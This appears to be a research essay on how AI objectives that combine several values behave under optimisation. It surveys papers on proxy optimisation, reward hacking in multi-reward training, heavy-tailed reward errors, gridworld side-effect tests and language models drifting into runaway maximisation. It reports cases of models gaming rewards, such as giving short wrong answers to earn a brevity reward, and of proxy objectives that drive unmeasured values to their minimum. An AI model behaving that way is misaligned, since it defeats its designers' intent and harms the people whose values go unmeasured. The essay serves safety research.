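- The AI keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest score available.

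If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed capacity to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Diminishing returns don't protect a value that the aggregate omits, because the AI will give it up for any gain in the included values, however small. Suppose the aggregate in the 12-unit example covers health and friendship but omits learning. The person already has 5 points of learning, which take 5 units of effort to maintain, and the AI can divert those units. Maximising the sum of logs then gives (25.5, 17, 0) for health, friendship and learning, and maximising the soft minimum with β = 1 gives (20.6, 20.2, 0). If the AI maximises that soft minimum in its bounded form,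 a sum of negative exponentials, it gives up the last point of learning to raise its score by about six billionths of a point. The hard minimum isn't strictly increasing in each value, but it leads to the same loss, because the AI can divide the freed effort between health and friendship and raise both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. They also prove when the damage can be arbitrarily large. Some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the achievable states above any given level of true utility must form a bounded region. One sufficient condition is that each attribute's true benefit, per unit of capacity it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute rises. (The condition also requires the benefits and the capacity used to be sums of separate terms, and the capacity that each extra point uses to stay above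 some positive amount.)

Diminishing returns in what people value can make it worse to omit an attribute from the AI's objective. Suppose two attributes must total at most 10, the objective includes only the first, and the second can fall to −5. If true utility is their plain sum, moving from (5, 5) to (15, −5) leaves it unchanged. If true utility is −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂), it falls from about −0.01 to −148. A designer who uses a concave aggregate because human values have diminishing returns therefore has more reason to worry about what the aggregate omits.

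The main example is a system that ranks posts for users. True utility is the sum of four things the designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can total at most 100. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), utility is 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20, and end at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where it is 14.1. Replacing the plain sum of revenue and engagement with a soft minimum or a sum of logs gives the same final state, because the AI was already treating those two equally. The loss stops there because the limit applies to squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up some of the 100 instead of freeing more.

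One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, which is a range constraint of zero width. If the proxy also matches true utility while those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.

Another safeguard is to let a person replace the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, since between two checks an AI could destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. The safeguard is more reliable if the AI never wastes resources and moves slowly enough. The person can then tell it to work on the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of capacity, and revise the list as those attributes improve.

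Combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state if true utility is concave and the limits on capacity have a suitable shape. At each step, the AI may change only the attributes that bring the most and the least benefit per unit of capacity. Suppose true utility is the sum of logs and the person is at (15, 10, 2) in the 12-unit example. Another unit of effort would be worth 0.2 for health, 0.2 for friendship and 0.5 for learning. The person asks the AI to rebalance health and learning without changing friendship, which gives (10.5, 10, 3.5). Rebalancing friendship and learning then gives (10.5, 8.5, 4.25), and further steps approach the ideal (12, 8, 4).

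A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, wrote that much of the result depends on the assumptions about strict increase. This seems right, because the theorem applies only to things that compete with the AI's goals. An AI that plans someone's meals, for example, gains nothing by emptying their bookshelf. But more things compete for time, money and space as an AI takes on more of someone's life.

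A second reviewer doubted that keeping attributes constant is desirable. If the garden has a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy, the AI must keep cutting it back. The reviewer also noted that finding the most beneficial attributes seems to require the true utility function, and a person who had that could give it to the AI directly. The step-by-step method only requires the person to identify two attributes and describe the trade-off between them, but they still have to notice that the missing value exists. A third reviewer objected that the model assumes an AI able to take arbitrary actions, which no system could do at the time. General-purpose AI agents have since weakened that objection.

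### Balanced, but a hundred times too much

Even if nothing is missing, balance doesn't keep values near ordinary levels. The table shows what happens when the AI has 1,200 units of effort instead of 12.

| Rule | Best outcome with 12 units | Best outcome with 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (36, 0, 0) | (3,600, 0, 0) |
| Sum of logs | (12, 8, 4) | (1,200, 800, 400) |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | (7.3, 6.8, 6.2) | (655.3, 654.8, 654.2) |
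| Hard minimum | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | (654.5, 654.5, 654.5) |

The soft minimum now balances the three values almost perfectly, but each is about 100 times as high as before. Nobody knows what a life with 655 points of friendship would be like, or whether the learned value means anything at that level. The result depends on scores that keep rising, which the score for being well rested doesn't do.

A bounded function does not remove the incentive, even though its total can never exceed a fixed limit. For the sum of 1 − exp(−u) over three values, that limit is 3, and 12 units of effort bring the total within 0.004 of it. Each further unit still adds something, so an AI with 1,200 units uses the other 1,188 to gain the last 0.004 of a point. It again makes the same choices as under the soft minimum with β = 1.

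The AI stops early only if there is a penalty for using effort. If each unit subtracts 0.01 points, the AI raises a value until another unit would add less than 0.01 points. Health then ends at 5.7, friendship at 5.3 and learning at 4.6. This takes 9.2 units, and the AI leaves the rest unused. The next table shows how many units it would use at different penalties if it had an unlimited supply.

| Cost of one unit of effort | Sum of 1 − exp(−u) | Sum of logs | Soft minimum, β = 1 |
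|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 300 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 13.4 | 3,000 | no limit |
| 0.000001 | 26.0 | 3,000,000 | no limit |

The bounded sum is by far the safest, because cutting the penalty on effort tenfold adds only about 4.2 units of effort. A designer can get the penalty badly wrong and still have an AI that stops. With the sum of logs, the same mistake multiplies the effort by ten. The log-sum-exp soft minimum keeps rising by about 0.55 points per unit of effort once all three values are receiving effort, so the AI will use all the effort available if the penalty is below that rate. The bounded sum and the soft minimum always agree about outcomes that are certain when effort has no penalty, but they can disagree once a penalty is added.

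A function that becomes completely flat also works. If each score stops counting above 10, the AI reaches its goal after 18.3 units and gains nothing by continuing. It also loses nothing, so a designer would still want to add a small penalty for using resources. The penalty has to cover everything the AI uses, including the work of people or other programs that it recruits. Ceilings on the variables would stop the growth more directly, though the AI could still use resources to make those variables steadier.

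### One nearly hopeless value

Protecting the worst-served value can itself produce an extreme outcome when that value hardly responds to effort. Suppose a severe memory disorder means each unit of effort raises learning by only 0.001 points. The AI again has 12 units of effort, and there is no penalty for using them.

| Rule | Units spent on learning | Outcome (health, friendship, learning) |
|---|---|---|
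| Hard minimum | 11.99 | (0.012, 0.012, 0.012) |
| Harmonic mean | 11.5 | (0.63, 0.52, 0.012) |
| Soft minimum, β = 2 | 8.8 | (4.0, 3.8, 0.009) |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 5.5 | (8.0, 7.6, 0.006) |
| Sum of logs | 4 | (12, 8, 0.004) |
| Sum of square roots | 0.002 | (21.6, 9.6, 0.000002) |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 0 | (16.8, 12.8, 0) |

The hard minimum leaves the person with almost no health and no friends to gain about a hundredth of a point of learning. The soft minimum with β = 1 is less extreme because it first raises health and friendship to about 8, but it then puts nearly all further effort into learning. Out of 1,200 units of effort, 1,192 go to learning, which reaches only 1.2. The sum of logs always gives learning a third of the effort.

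An AI maximising the soft minimum abandons a value that is impossible to raise. With β = 1 and 12 units of effort, it spends nothing on learning if each unit raises it by less than about 0.0000013 points. The danger is a value just above that threshold, because the AI still spends 1.7 units on learning when each unit adds only 0.00001 points. In practice, an AI can rarely be sure that a value is impossible to raise, so a small chance of success may keep it trying.

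Range normalisation would again limit learning to four units under both kinds of minimum, but they would now buy only 0.004 points.

Penalising effort is a better remedy here too. If the penalty is 0.01 points per unit and the AI maximises the bounded sum, it puts nothing into learning, because the first unit would add only 0.001. The person keeps 5.7 points of health and 5.3 of friendship. But if the penalty is 0.0001, the AI will put up to 2,303 units into learning, raising it to 2.3. Someone must therefore decide how much effort a nearly hopeless value deserves, and people often disagree about such cases in medicine.

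### Training can favour the easier reward instead

In the examples so far, the AI calculates the best allocation. Recent theory about language models describes the opposite failure, in which training neglects the harder goal. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for something easier, such as a short answer. It analyses GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards, measuring each reward's distance from the average in standard deviations.

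Their mathematical model contains a useless behaviour and two others. One behaviour aims for brevity, always earning that reward and sometimes being correct by luck. The other aims for correctness. In one of their examples, the results are as follows:

| Behaviour | Both rewards | One reward | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for brevity | 10% | 90% (brevity) | 0% |
| Aim for correctness | 10% | 81% (correctness) | 9% |

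Li and colleagues prove that if an aggregate treats the rewards symmetrically and scores one success higher than none, training converges to the behaviour that aims for brevity, even if the model starts out favouring correctness. Aiming for brevity has the advantage only because 9% of attempts at a correct answer earn nothing. The proof describes an idealised process that follows the average update and has only three behaviours, but the logic is simple enough to apply more widely.

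The theorem covers equal-weight sums and equal-weight log-sum-exp soft minimums. With β = 1, the soft minimum is −0.69 when neither reward is earned, −0.31 when one is, and 0.31 when both are. Aiming for brevity therefore gives an average score of −0.25, compared with −0.29 for aiming for correctness. Raising β shrinks this difference but never removes it.

The theorem doesn't cover the hard minimum, which gives no credit for brevity alone. But in the example, both behaviours score 10% under the hard minimum, so it doesn't favour aiming for correctness either. Li and colleagues tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model ended up guessing in nine tokens, and 12.5% of its answers were both correct and short, compared with 16.4% for a model trained with a different rule. The hard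 minimum rewards exactly the answers that are both correct and short, so the first model did worse even on the measure it was trained to maximise.

An alternative, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. A correct but long answer gets half credit, and a correct, short answer gets full credit. The reward that controls the gate is chosen by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. The method assumes that one reward matters most. This is reasonable for mathematics, but it is not obvious that health should count only when friendship is present, or vice versa.

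*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but changes its weights during training. With fixed equal weights, a model's total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 in five training steps while its accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because it had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. The paper's method increases the weight on rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving. Like a soft minimum of expected scores, it gives more weight to whatever is doing worst on average. On three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 61% accuracy with this method, 38% with fixed weights and 56% before training. Its format and length scores were lower than with fixed weights, but that seems a good trade for the higher accuracy.

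### When every learned value is wrong about the same outcome

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a common pattern of Goodhart effects in language models. Early in training, a high learned reward correlates with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a related theoretical result, in which an agent that pursues a goal over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

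*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their learned reward is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's normal output, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so the reward looks excellent in a test. But an AI that picks the answer with the highest reward always picks the strange one, which is the worst. Taking the logarithm of the reward, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change this, because the order of the three answers stays the same.

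Combining several learned values can help, depending on how their errors are related. Suppose an ordinary life scores (5, 5, 5) on health, friendship and learning. In an unfamiliar state, all three are actually zero, but each learned value has a 1% chance of giving a false score of 1,000. The table shows how many false scores it would take for the AI to prefer that state to the ordinary life.

| Rule | False scores needed | Chance if errors are independent | Chance if errors always coincide |
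|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, or sum of ln(1 + u) | 1 | 3.0% | 1% |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1% |
| Soft minimum with β = 1, hard minimum, or sum of logs | 3 | 0.0001% | 1% |

If the AI examines 10,000 such states and the errors are independent, a sum scores about 300 of them above the ordinary life. The sharper minimums will probably reject them all. But if the errors always coincide, every rule in the table accepts about 100 of the states. Adding more values makes it even less likely that independent errors will get such a state past a minimum, but it doesn't help with errors that all the values share.

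Shared errors seem likely for human values, because developers may train every learned value on the same people's reports, using the same underlying model. A drug that made someone describe everything in their life as wonderful would then raise the scores for health, friendship and learning together. Li and colleagues note that groups of reward models also share systematic errors. Such errors would be less likely to coincide if developers used different kinds of evidence for different values, such as medical tests for health and friends' accounts for friendship.

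The size of the errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a learned reward as true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds a given level shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that level rises. Developers often try to limit the damage from errors by penalising *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can then reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, and its true utility may not improve at all.

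For example, suppose the chance that an ordinary answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. The model can raise its average reward by more than 10 if one answer in 100 has a reward above 1,000, which requires a divergence of about 0.15. One answer in 100,000 with a reward above a million also raises the average by more than 10, but requires a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the chance were instead exp(−t), which is light-tailed, either change would require a divergence of about 10.

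Taking the logarithm of the reward removes this particular incentive. If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, the chance that its logarithm exceeds y is exp(−3y), which is light-tailed. After this change, the two plans would raise the average by about 0.07 and 0.0001, so rarer and larger errors are no longer worth pursuing. A bounded function has no tail. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case.

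The designer has to transform each outcome's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded function of the *average* reward, combined with a penalty on divergence, makes the problem worse. The model can get nearly all the reward available from rare errors, then gains by keeping the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A soft minimum of expected scores has a similar weakness. Suppose three learned values each reach a false score of 1,000 in one outcome out of a hundred, always in different outcomes, and every other score is zero. Each value averages 10, so a soft minimum of the averages is also 10. If the AI instead takes the soft minimum with β = 1 in each outcome and then averages, it gets about 0.01. (Both figures use the version that equals the common score when all the values are equal.)

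Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts and a search for texts with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, and the search found no text that a language model could exploit with only a small divergence. Producing the best text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

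Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee good outcomes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true utility rise without limit. But they also give a counterexample in which large errors occur only when true utility is between −1 and 1. An AI that accepts only very high scores will then nearly always select mediocre outcomes with large errors. As the minimum accepted score rises, true utility tends to 1 and goes no higher. The paper gives this limit as 0, but within that range higher true utility still makes the minimum score easier to reach. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between errors and true utility explains why earlier experiments found that optimising reward models eventually made results worse.

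Limiting scores can also hide important differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading AI, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the rewards to a fixed range, the AI has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. The function −exp(−u) avoids half of this problem because it limits how much a high score can add but not how much a low score can subtract. However, a falsely low score also counts in full, so a single mistaken value can make the AI reject an outcome that would be good for the person.

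## What have experiments found?

Most direct tests of these formulas use gridworlds with two or three hand-coded scores. Many build on MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), which Matthias Rolf published in 2020. MORE turns each objective's score x into −exp(−x) and adds the results. When outcomes are certain, this ranks options the same way as the log-sum-exp soft minimum with β = 1. In *Getting Priorities Right* (2022), Al-Husaini and Rolf used a related framework, C-MORE, to balance an agent's curiosity against more urgent needs such as looking after itself.

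### Four transforms in four small worlds

Smith and colleagues proposed four transforms in their 2021 workshop paper. The agent applies a transform to each objective's score and adds the results. The table shows what each transform does to a loss of 3, a gain of 3 and a gain of 30.

| Transform | Formula | x = −3 | x = 3 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) | ln(1 + x) for gains, 1 − exp(−x) for losses | −19.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
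| ELA (exponential loss aversion) | 1 − exp(−x) | −19.1 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) | 1 + x − exp(−x) | −22.1 | 3.95 | 31 |
| SEBA (squared error based alignment), performance | x | −3 | 3 | 30 |
| SEBA, alignment | −x², for x at or below 0 | −9 | – | – |

ELA is Rolf's function with 1 added, so that doing nothing scores zero. It hardly responds to gains above a few points. SFELLA penalises losses as heavily as ELA but keeps responding to gains, and LELA treats large gains almost as a plain sum would. SEBA is the only one that treats the two kinds of objective differently.

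Smith and colleagues tested the transforms in four gridworlds that Peter Vamplew and colleagues had used to study how AI can avoid side effects:

- In *Breakable Bottles*, an agent carries two bottles along a row of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- *Unbreakable Bottles* is the same, except that the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped.
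- In *Sokoban*, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take longer and push it somewhere it can still move.
- In *Doors*, the agent can walk around a corridor in 10 steps, go through two doors in 6 steps and leave them open, or close them behind it and take 8.

The agent gets two rewards. The *performance reward* gives points for reaching the goal or delivering bottles and subtracts one for each step. The *alignment reward* penalises bottles on the ground, a box out of place or open doors. A third score, which the agent never sees, measures how well it really did. It is the performance reward minus a penalty for lasting damage: 50 points for each bottle left on the ground, 25 for each wall the box touches and 10 for each open door.

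The comparison agent was Vamplew and colleagues' thresholded agent, which first tries to raise alignment to a set level and then maximises performance. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes under nine conditions. One used the original rewards, and the other eight multiplied either the performance or the alignment reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so Smith and colleagues focused on the average hidden score during training. This matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes do damage. Here are some of the results for Breakable Bottles:

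| Condition | SFELLA | ELA | LELA | SEBA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Alignment × 0.01 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Alignment × 100 | −4.3 | 4.0 | −3.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Performance × 0.01 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Performance × 100 | 5.4 | −16.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.0 |

Every transform failed in at least one setting. ELA did worst when the performance reward was made larger. In Doors, multiplying that reward by 100 lowered ELA's score from 3.2 to −27.9, probably because ELA's output stops rising when performance is high. At the precision computers normally use, it gives exactly 1 for performances of both 340 and 360, so the agent can't tell which is better.

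LELA had the opposite problem. Its score in Doors was the best with the original rewards, at 8.6, but fell to about zero when the performance reward was 10 or 100 times as large. LELA counts large gains almost in full, so a large enough performance reward outweighs the open doors.

SFELLA worked well with larger performance rewards, since a logarithm turns a hundredfold increase into a modest one. It did poorly when the alignment reward was 100 times as large. For an action with an expected alignment score of −0.1, SFELLA normally subtracts about 0.1 points, but it subtracts about 22,000 after the reward is multiplied by 100. Fifty points of performance add only 3.9, so the agent avoids almost any risk.

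SEBA performed poorly partly because it assumes that alignment scores are never positive, which didn't match the test. The gridworlds rewarded changes in alignment, so repairing damage could earn a positive score. SEBA squares each score and puts a minus sign in front, so a repair that scores 1 becomes −1 and is treated as more damage.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SFELLA performed well in the widest range of conditions, though there was no clear winner. SFELLA broke fewer bottles than the thresholded agent in most conditions of Breakable Bottles. In Unbreakable Bottles, where the agent can undo its mistakes, SFELLA scored worse on alignment than the thresholded agent at every scale.

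These experiments tested two hand-written rewards in tiny worlds. The agents also learned from scratch in each condition, so the results don't show whether a trained agent would still perform well if the size of its rewards suddenly changed.

### The weighted sum does better than expected

The journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022), repeated each condition 100 times and added a plain sum of the two rewards for comparison. Multiplying the alignment reward by 100 before adding is the same as giving it a weight of 100, so the rescaling tests also show how well a weighted sum does. The table gives average hidden scores during training.

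| Gridworld | SFELLA | Threshold | Equal-weight sum | Sum with alignment weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 | 10.9 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |

The sum with a weight of 100 did nearly as well as SFELLA in three gridworlds and far better in Sokoban. After training, it had the best or nearly the best score in all four. This is unsurprising because the hidden score is a kind of weighted sum, in which one unit of damage counts as much as losing 10 to 50 points of performance. An agent that adds its rewards with suitable weights is therefore pursuing almost the right goal. The gridworlds test whether an agent avoids side effects, and they provide little evidence about the problem that soft minimums are meant to solve, where no fixed weights would produce a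 good balance.

SFELLA did well in three of the gridworlds without any tuning, whereas the alternative requires someone to know that a weight of about 100 is needed. SFELLA was also the only one of the four agents that learned to close the doors when the alignment reward was a tenth of its original size. It scored 43 after training, while the others scored 25, the score for leaving both doors open.

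Unlike the weighted sum, however, SFELLA requires a designer to get the absolute size of both rewards right, as well as the ratio between them. For a sum, only the ratio matters, so making alignment 100 times larger has the same effect on choices as making performance 100 times smaller. In Breakable Bottles, SFELLA scored −3.5 with the first change and 5.5 with the second.

The biggest change between the workshop paper and the journal version was in Sokoban, where SFELLA's average score during training with the original rewards fell from 11.1 to −10.3. Its average after training was 4.36. The safe push scores 40 and pushing the box into the corner scores −4, so the average would be exactly 4.36 if 19 of the 100 runs learned the safe push and the other 81 pushed the box into the corner.

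Luck might explain part of the difference, because the workshop paper describes running each experiment once per condition. But SFELLA also did well in that paper when the performance reward was 10 or 100 times as large, and only 16 of the 100 later runs seem to have succeeded in each of those conditions. If the runs were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be about one in 200, so something else about the experiment may have changed. Smith and colleagues suggest that Sokoban may especially require an agent to get alignment right before it seeks performance, but that doesn't explain why SFELLA succeeded the first time.

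The journal version gives mixed support for SFELLA. Across the 32 rescaled tests, SFELLA did significantly better than the thresholded agent in 16 and significantly worse in 7. Smith and colleagues had predicted that its advantage would be greatest when the scales changed, but they acknowledged that this was wrong.

### Why a smooth curve can be easier to learn from

SFELLA's clearest advantage over the thresholded agent was in Breakable Bottles, where both reached the best score but SFELLA did so sooner. In some runs, the thresholded agent stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until about episode 4,000.

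The thresholded agent could get stuck after picking up two bottles. If it moved, it might drop one, which would take alignment below the threshold, and no amount of performance could make up for that. While it was exploring by taking random actions, the risk was high enough that it chose not to finish the task. SFELLA always gives performance some weight, so it kept delivering bottles and learned from the results.

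To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues made SFELLA more like a threshold by rounding its scores before transforming them. SFELLA scored 6.6 in Breakable Bottles when they rounded alignment to the nearest 0.01. It scored 4.1 when they rounded to the nearest whole number and 1.4 when they rounded to the nearest 100, slightly below the thresholded agent's 1.8.

This supports the idea that small differences in score help an agent learn. However, the coarsest rounding isn't a fair imitation of a threshold, because it makes a slightly damaging action look the same as a harmless one, whereas Vamplew and colleagues chose their threshold carefully. In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding alignment more coarsely raised SFELLA's score slightly, from 27.9 to 28.8.

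Getting stuck is likely to be a bigger problem with more values. Suppose an AI uses a hard minimum to compare each action with doing nothing, and every action has an independent 5% chance of making any given value slightly worse. About 36% of actions would harm none of 20 values, but fewer than 1% would harm none of 100, so with 100 values the AI would almost always do nothing. SFELLA is less prone to this because it subtracts only about 0.1 points for a loss of 0.1 and adds 0.7 for a gain of 1.

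Smith and colleagues suggest that an AI could ask a person for help whenever its transform rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the AI has no other workable plan. This seems sensible, since those are the cases where the choice of formula matters. They haven't tested the idea, and their experiments included at most three objectives.

### Food, drink and gold

The journal version's last experiment comes closest to testing the case for diminishing returns. An agent moves between a food square and a drink square, with an empty square between them. Collecting either resource uses up some of the other. The agent also remembers what it has collected, but each amount counts for less over time, falling to half after about 69 steps.

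An agent that adds its food and drink scores together settles on one of the two squares, because moving between them is penalized. This is the same failure as putting all 12 units of effort into health. MORE and SFELLA both prevent it, and agents using either transform go back and forth between the squares. The experiment had 100 runs of 20,000 steps each, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

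Smith and colleagues then added gold, which the agent doesn't use up but still gives up food and drink to collect. They doubled its value repeatedly, from 0.1 to 1.6 points per step on the gold square. At 1.6, SFELLA collected 413 more points of gold than MORE over the last 5,000 steps, while SFELLA's food and drink scores averaged about −2. MORE went to the gold square most often when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4 points, and less often as gold became more valuable.

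This follows from the shape of the MORE function. Once the agent has a few points of gold, −exp(−x) is so close to its limit of zero that more gold adds almost nothing, while each trip still reduces its food and drink. When each step on the gold square is worth more, the agent reaches this point after fewer visits.

The better behaviour depends on what gold stands for. If it is money that pays for something important, ignoring a large amount of it is wasteful. If food and drink stand for health and friendship, many people would prefer MORE's caution, since SFELLA's logarithm sets no fixed limit on how much a gain in gold can add. Smith and colleagues wanted their design to respond to large gains, so they count this result as a success.

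MORE also spent more time travelling than SFELLA. When gold was worth 1.6, MORE spent 1,855 of the last 5,000 steps on the empty square, compared with 1,620 for SFELLA. Smith and colleagues think this is because MORE puts more weight on keeping the values balanced at each moment, while SFELLA allows a temporary imbalance and corrects it later. Constantly balancing the values can therefore leave less time for serving them.

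### Tests of whether an agent knows when to stop

Most benchmarks reward an agent for getting more of something. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced gridworlds that also penalise an agent for getting too much. Each of the eight main environments tests a different combination of needs and hazards.

In the simplest homeostatic test, an agent loses points if it eats too little or too much. Another test adds drink, and eating can't make up for thirst. Two more add gold and then silver, which have no upper limit but can have diminishing returns. A good agent should collect some of each without neglecting food and drink. In the sustainability test, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce and stops growing if the agent eats the last of it.

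The suite has eight main scores: too little food, too much food, too little drink, too much drink, injury, gold, silver and cooperation (letting another agent reach the resources). All are hand-written, and most environments use only some of them. Agents train on one set of randomly generated layouts and are tested on another, so they can't simply memorise a map. But the test layouts contain the same kinds of objects at similar levels, so they aren't far from the training data.

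Pihlakas notes that some goals could be "perfect complements", like left and right shoes. Extra right shoes are almost useless to someone with only one left shoe, as a hard minimum describes. He hasn't included a test with such goals, but one would be useful because it would show whether an agent can find the scarce item when everything else is easy to get.

He also argues that agents shouldn't be able to game these benchmarks, because the scoring has many objectives and diminishing returns. That claim seems too strong. An agent can't score well by collecting only gold, but it might still do well on every score while harming something that none of them measures. There is much more room for this in the real world than in a gridworld with few objects.

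The suite is more useful for finding failures than for showing that a formula is safe. Pihlakas has reported that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms do poorly on it, and that adding imitation learning, in which an agent copies examples of good behaviour, was not enough to fix this. So an agent can fail to balance its goals even when its score rewards balance.

### Language models that start well and then drift

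*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on similar problems, using simple text descriptions instead of a grid. In each test, the model had to manage a renewable resource, keep one quantity near a target, keep several quantities near their targets, or balance several unlimited objectives with diminishing returns. Each test ran for many steps and gave the model explicit feedback on every objective.

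An old worry about reinforcement learning is that an agent told to make paperclips might never stop. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta set out to learn whether such problems were still relevant. People often assume that language models are safer in this respect because they learn to predict text and don't persistently pursue a goal.

The models often showed that they understood the objectives and acted sensibly for many steps before failing. Some ignored the target they were supposed to stay near and kept increasing the quantity. Others stopped balancing several objectives and maximised only one, or fell into a repeating pattern that copied their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that these failures occurred reliably. They argue that losing track of the conversation doesn't fully explain the failures, because the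 behaviour looked so much like runaway optimisation.

A short test would have missed this, and even in a long one, the total score might not reveal it. Suppose a model can collect one unit of either of two resources at each step. It alternates between them for 40 steps, then collects only the first for the next 60, ending with 80 units of the first and 20 of the second. If u units of a resource score ln(1 + u), the model's total score is 7.4, compared with 7.9 for perfect balance. The loss looks minor, even though the model has stopped collecting the second resource. Tests for drift therefore need to track each objective over time.

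It is less clear that the models were pursuing a goal. A model stuck repeating "collect the first resource" will accumulate that resource without limit, whether or not it is trying to maximise it. One test would be to swap the effects of two actions halfway through a run. A model that was maximising the first resource would switch to the other action instead of repeating the same one. The difference matters because a designer could interrupt a repeating pattern by summarising the history, but this wouldn't help with a model that had adopted the wrong goal.

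In both cases, the experiment tests whether models follow a balanced objective stated in words. It doesn't test what happens when developers train a model on a soft minimum or a concave sum. The failures are therefore not evidence against those formulas, but they show that a good formula isn't enough if the model stops following it after a while. The objectives were again few and hand-written. The latest version of the paper is from February 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

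### Training language models on several learned rewards

Language-model training provides most of the evidence about rewards that are learned from people. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined a learned reward for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. They transformed each reward r using a *log-sigmoid*:

ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))) )

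Here r₀ is a reference score for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that people would prefer the answer to one with the reference score. If we call an answer "good" when it wins that comparison, and assume the two judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

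Suppose one answer scores 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, while another scores 1 point above it on both. A plain sum gives each answer 2. The first answer has a 98% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 12% chance on harmlessness, which multiply to a 12% chance of being good on both. The second has a 73% chance on each and a 53% chance of being good on both, so it scores clearly higher under the log-sigmoid.

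The transform also limits how much one reward can make up for another. An answer at the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness has a 50% chance of being good on each. Even perfect helpfulness would only double the combined probability, so it can't make up for harmlessness falling from 50% to below 25%, a drop of more than 1.1 points in the harmlessness reward.

This protection disappears when both rewards are well below the reference, because the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line there. An answer whose rewards are 10 and 2 points below the reference scores −12.1, and one with both rewards 6 points below scores −12.0, so the balanced answer is ahead by only about 0.1. With a log-sum-exp soft minimum at β = 1, it would be ahead by about 3.3. If the developers set the reference too high, the log-sigmoid therefore works much like the plain sum it was meant to replace.

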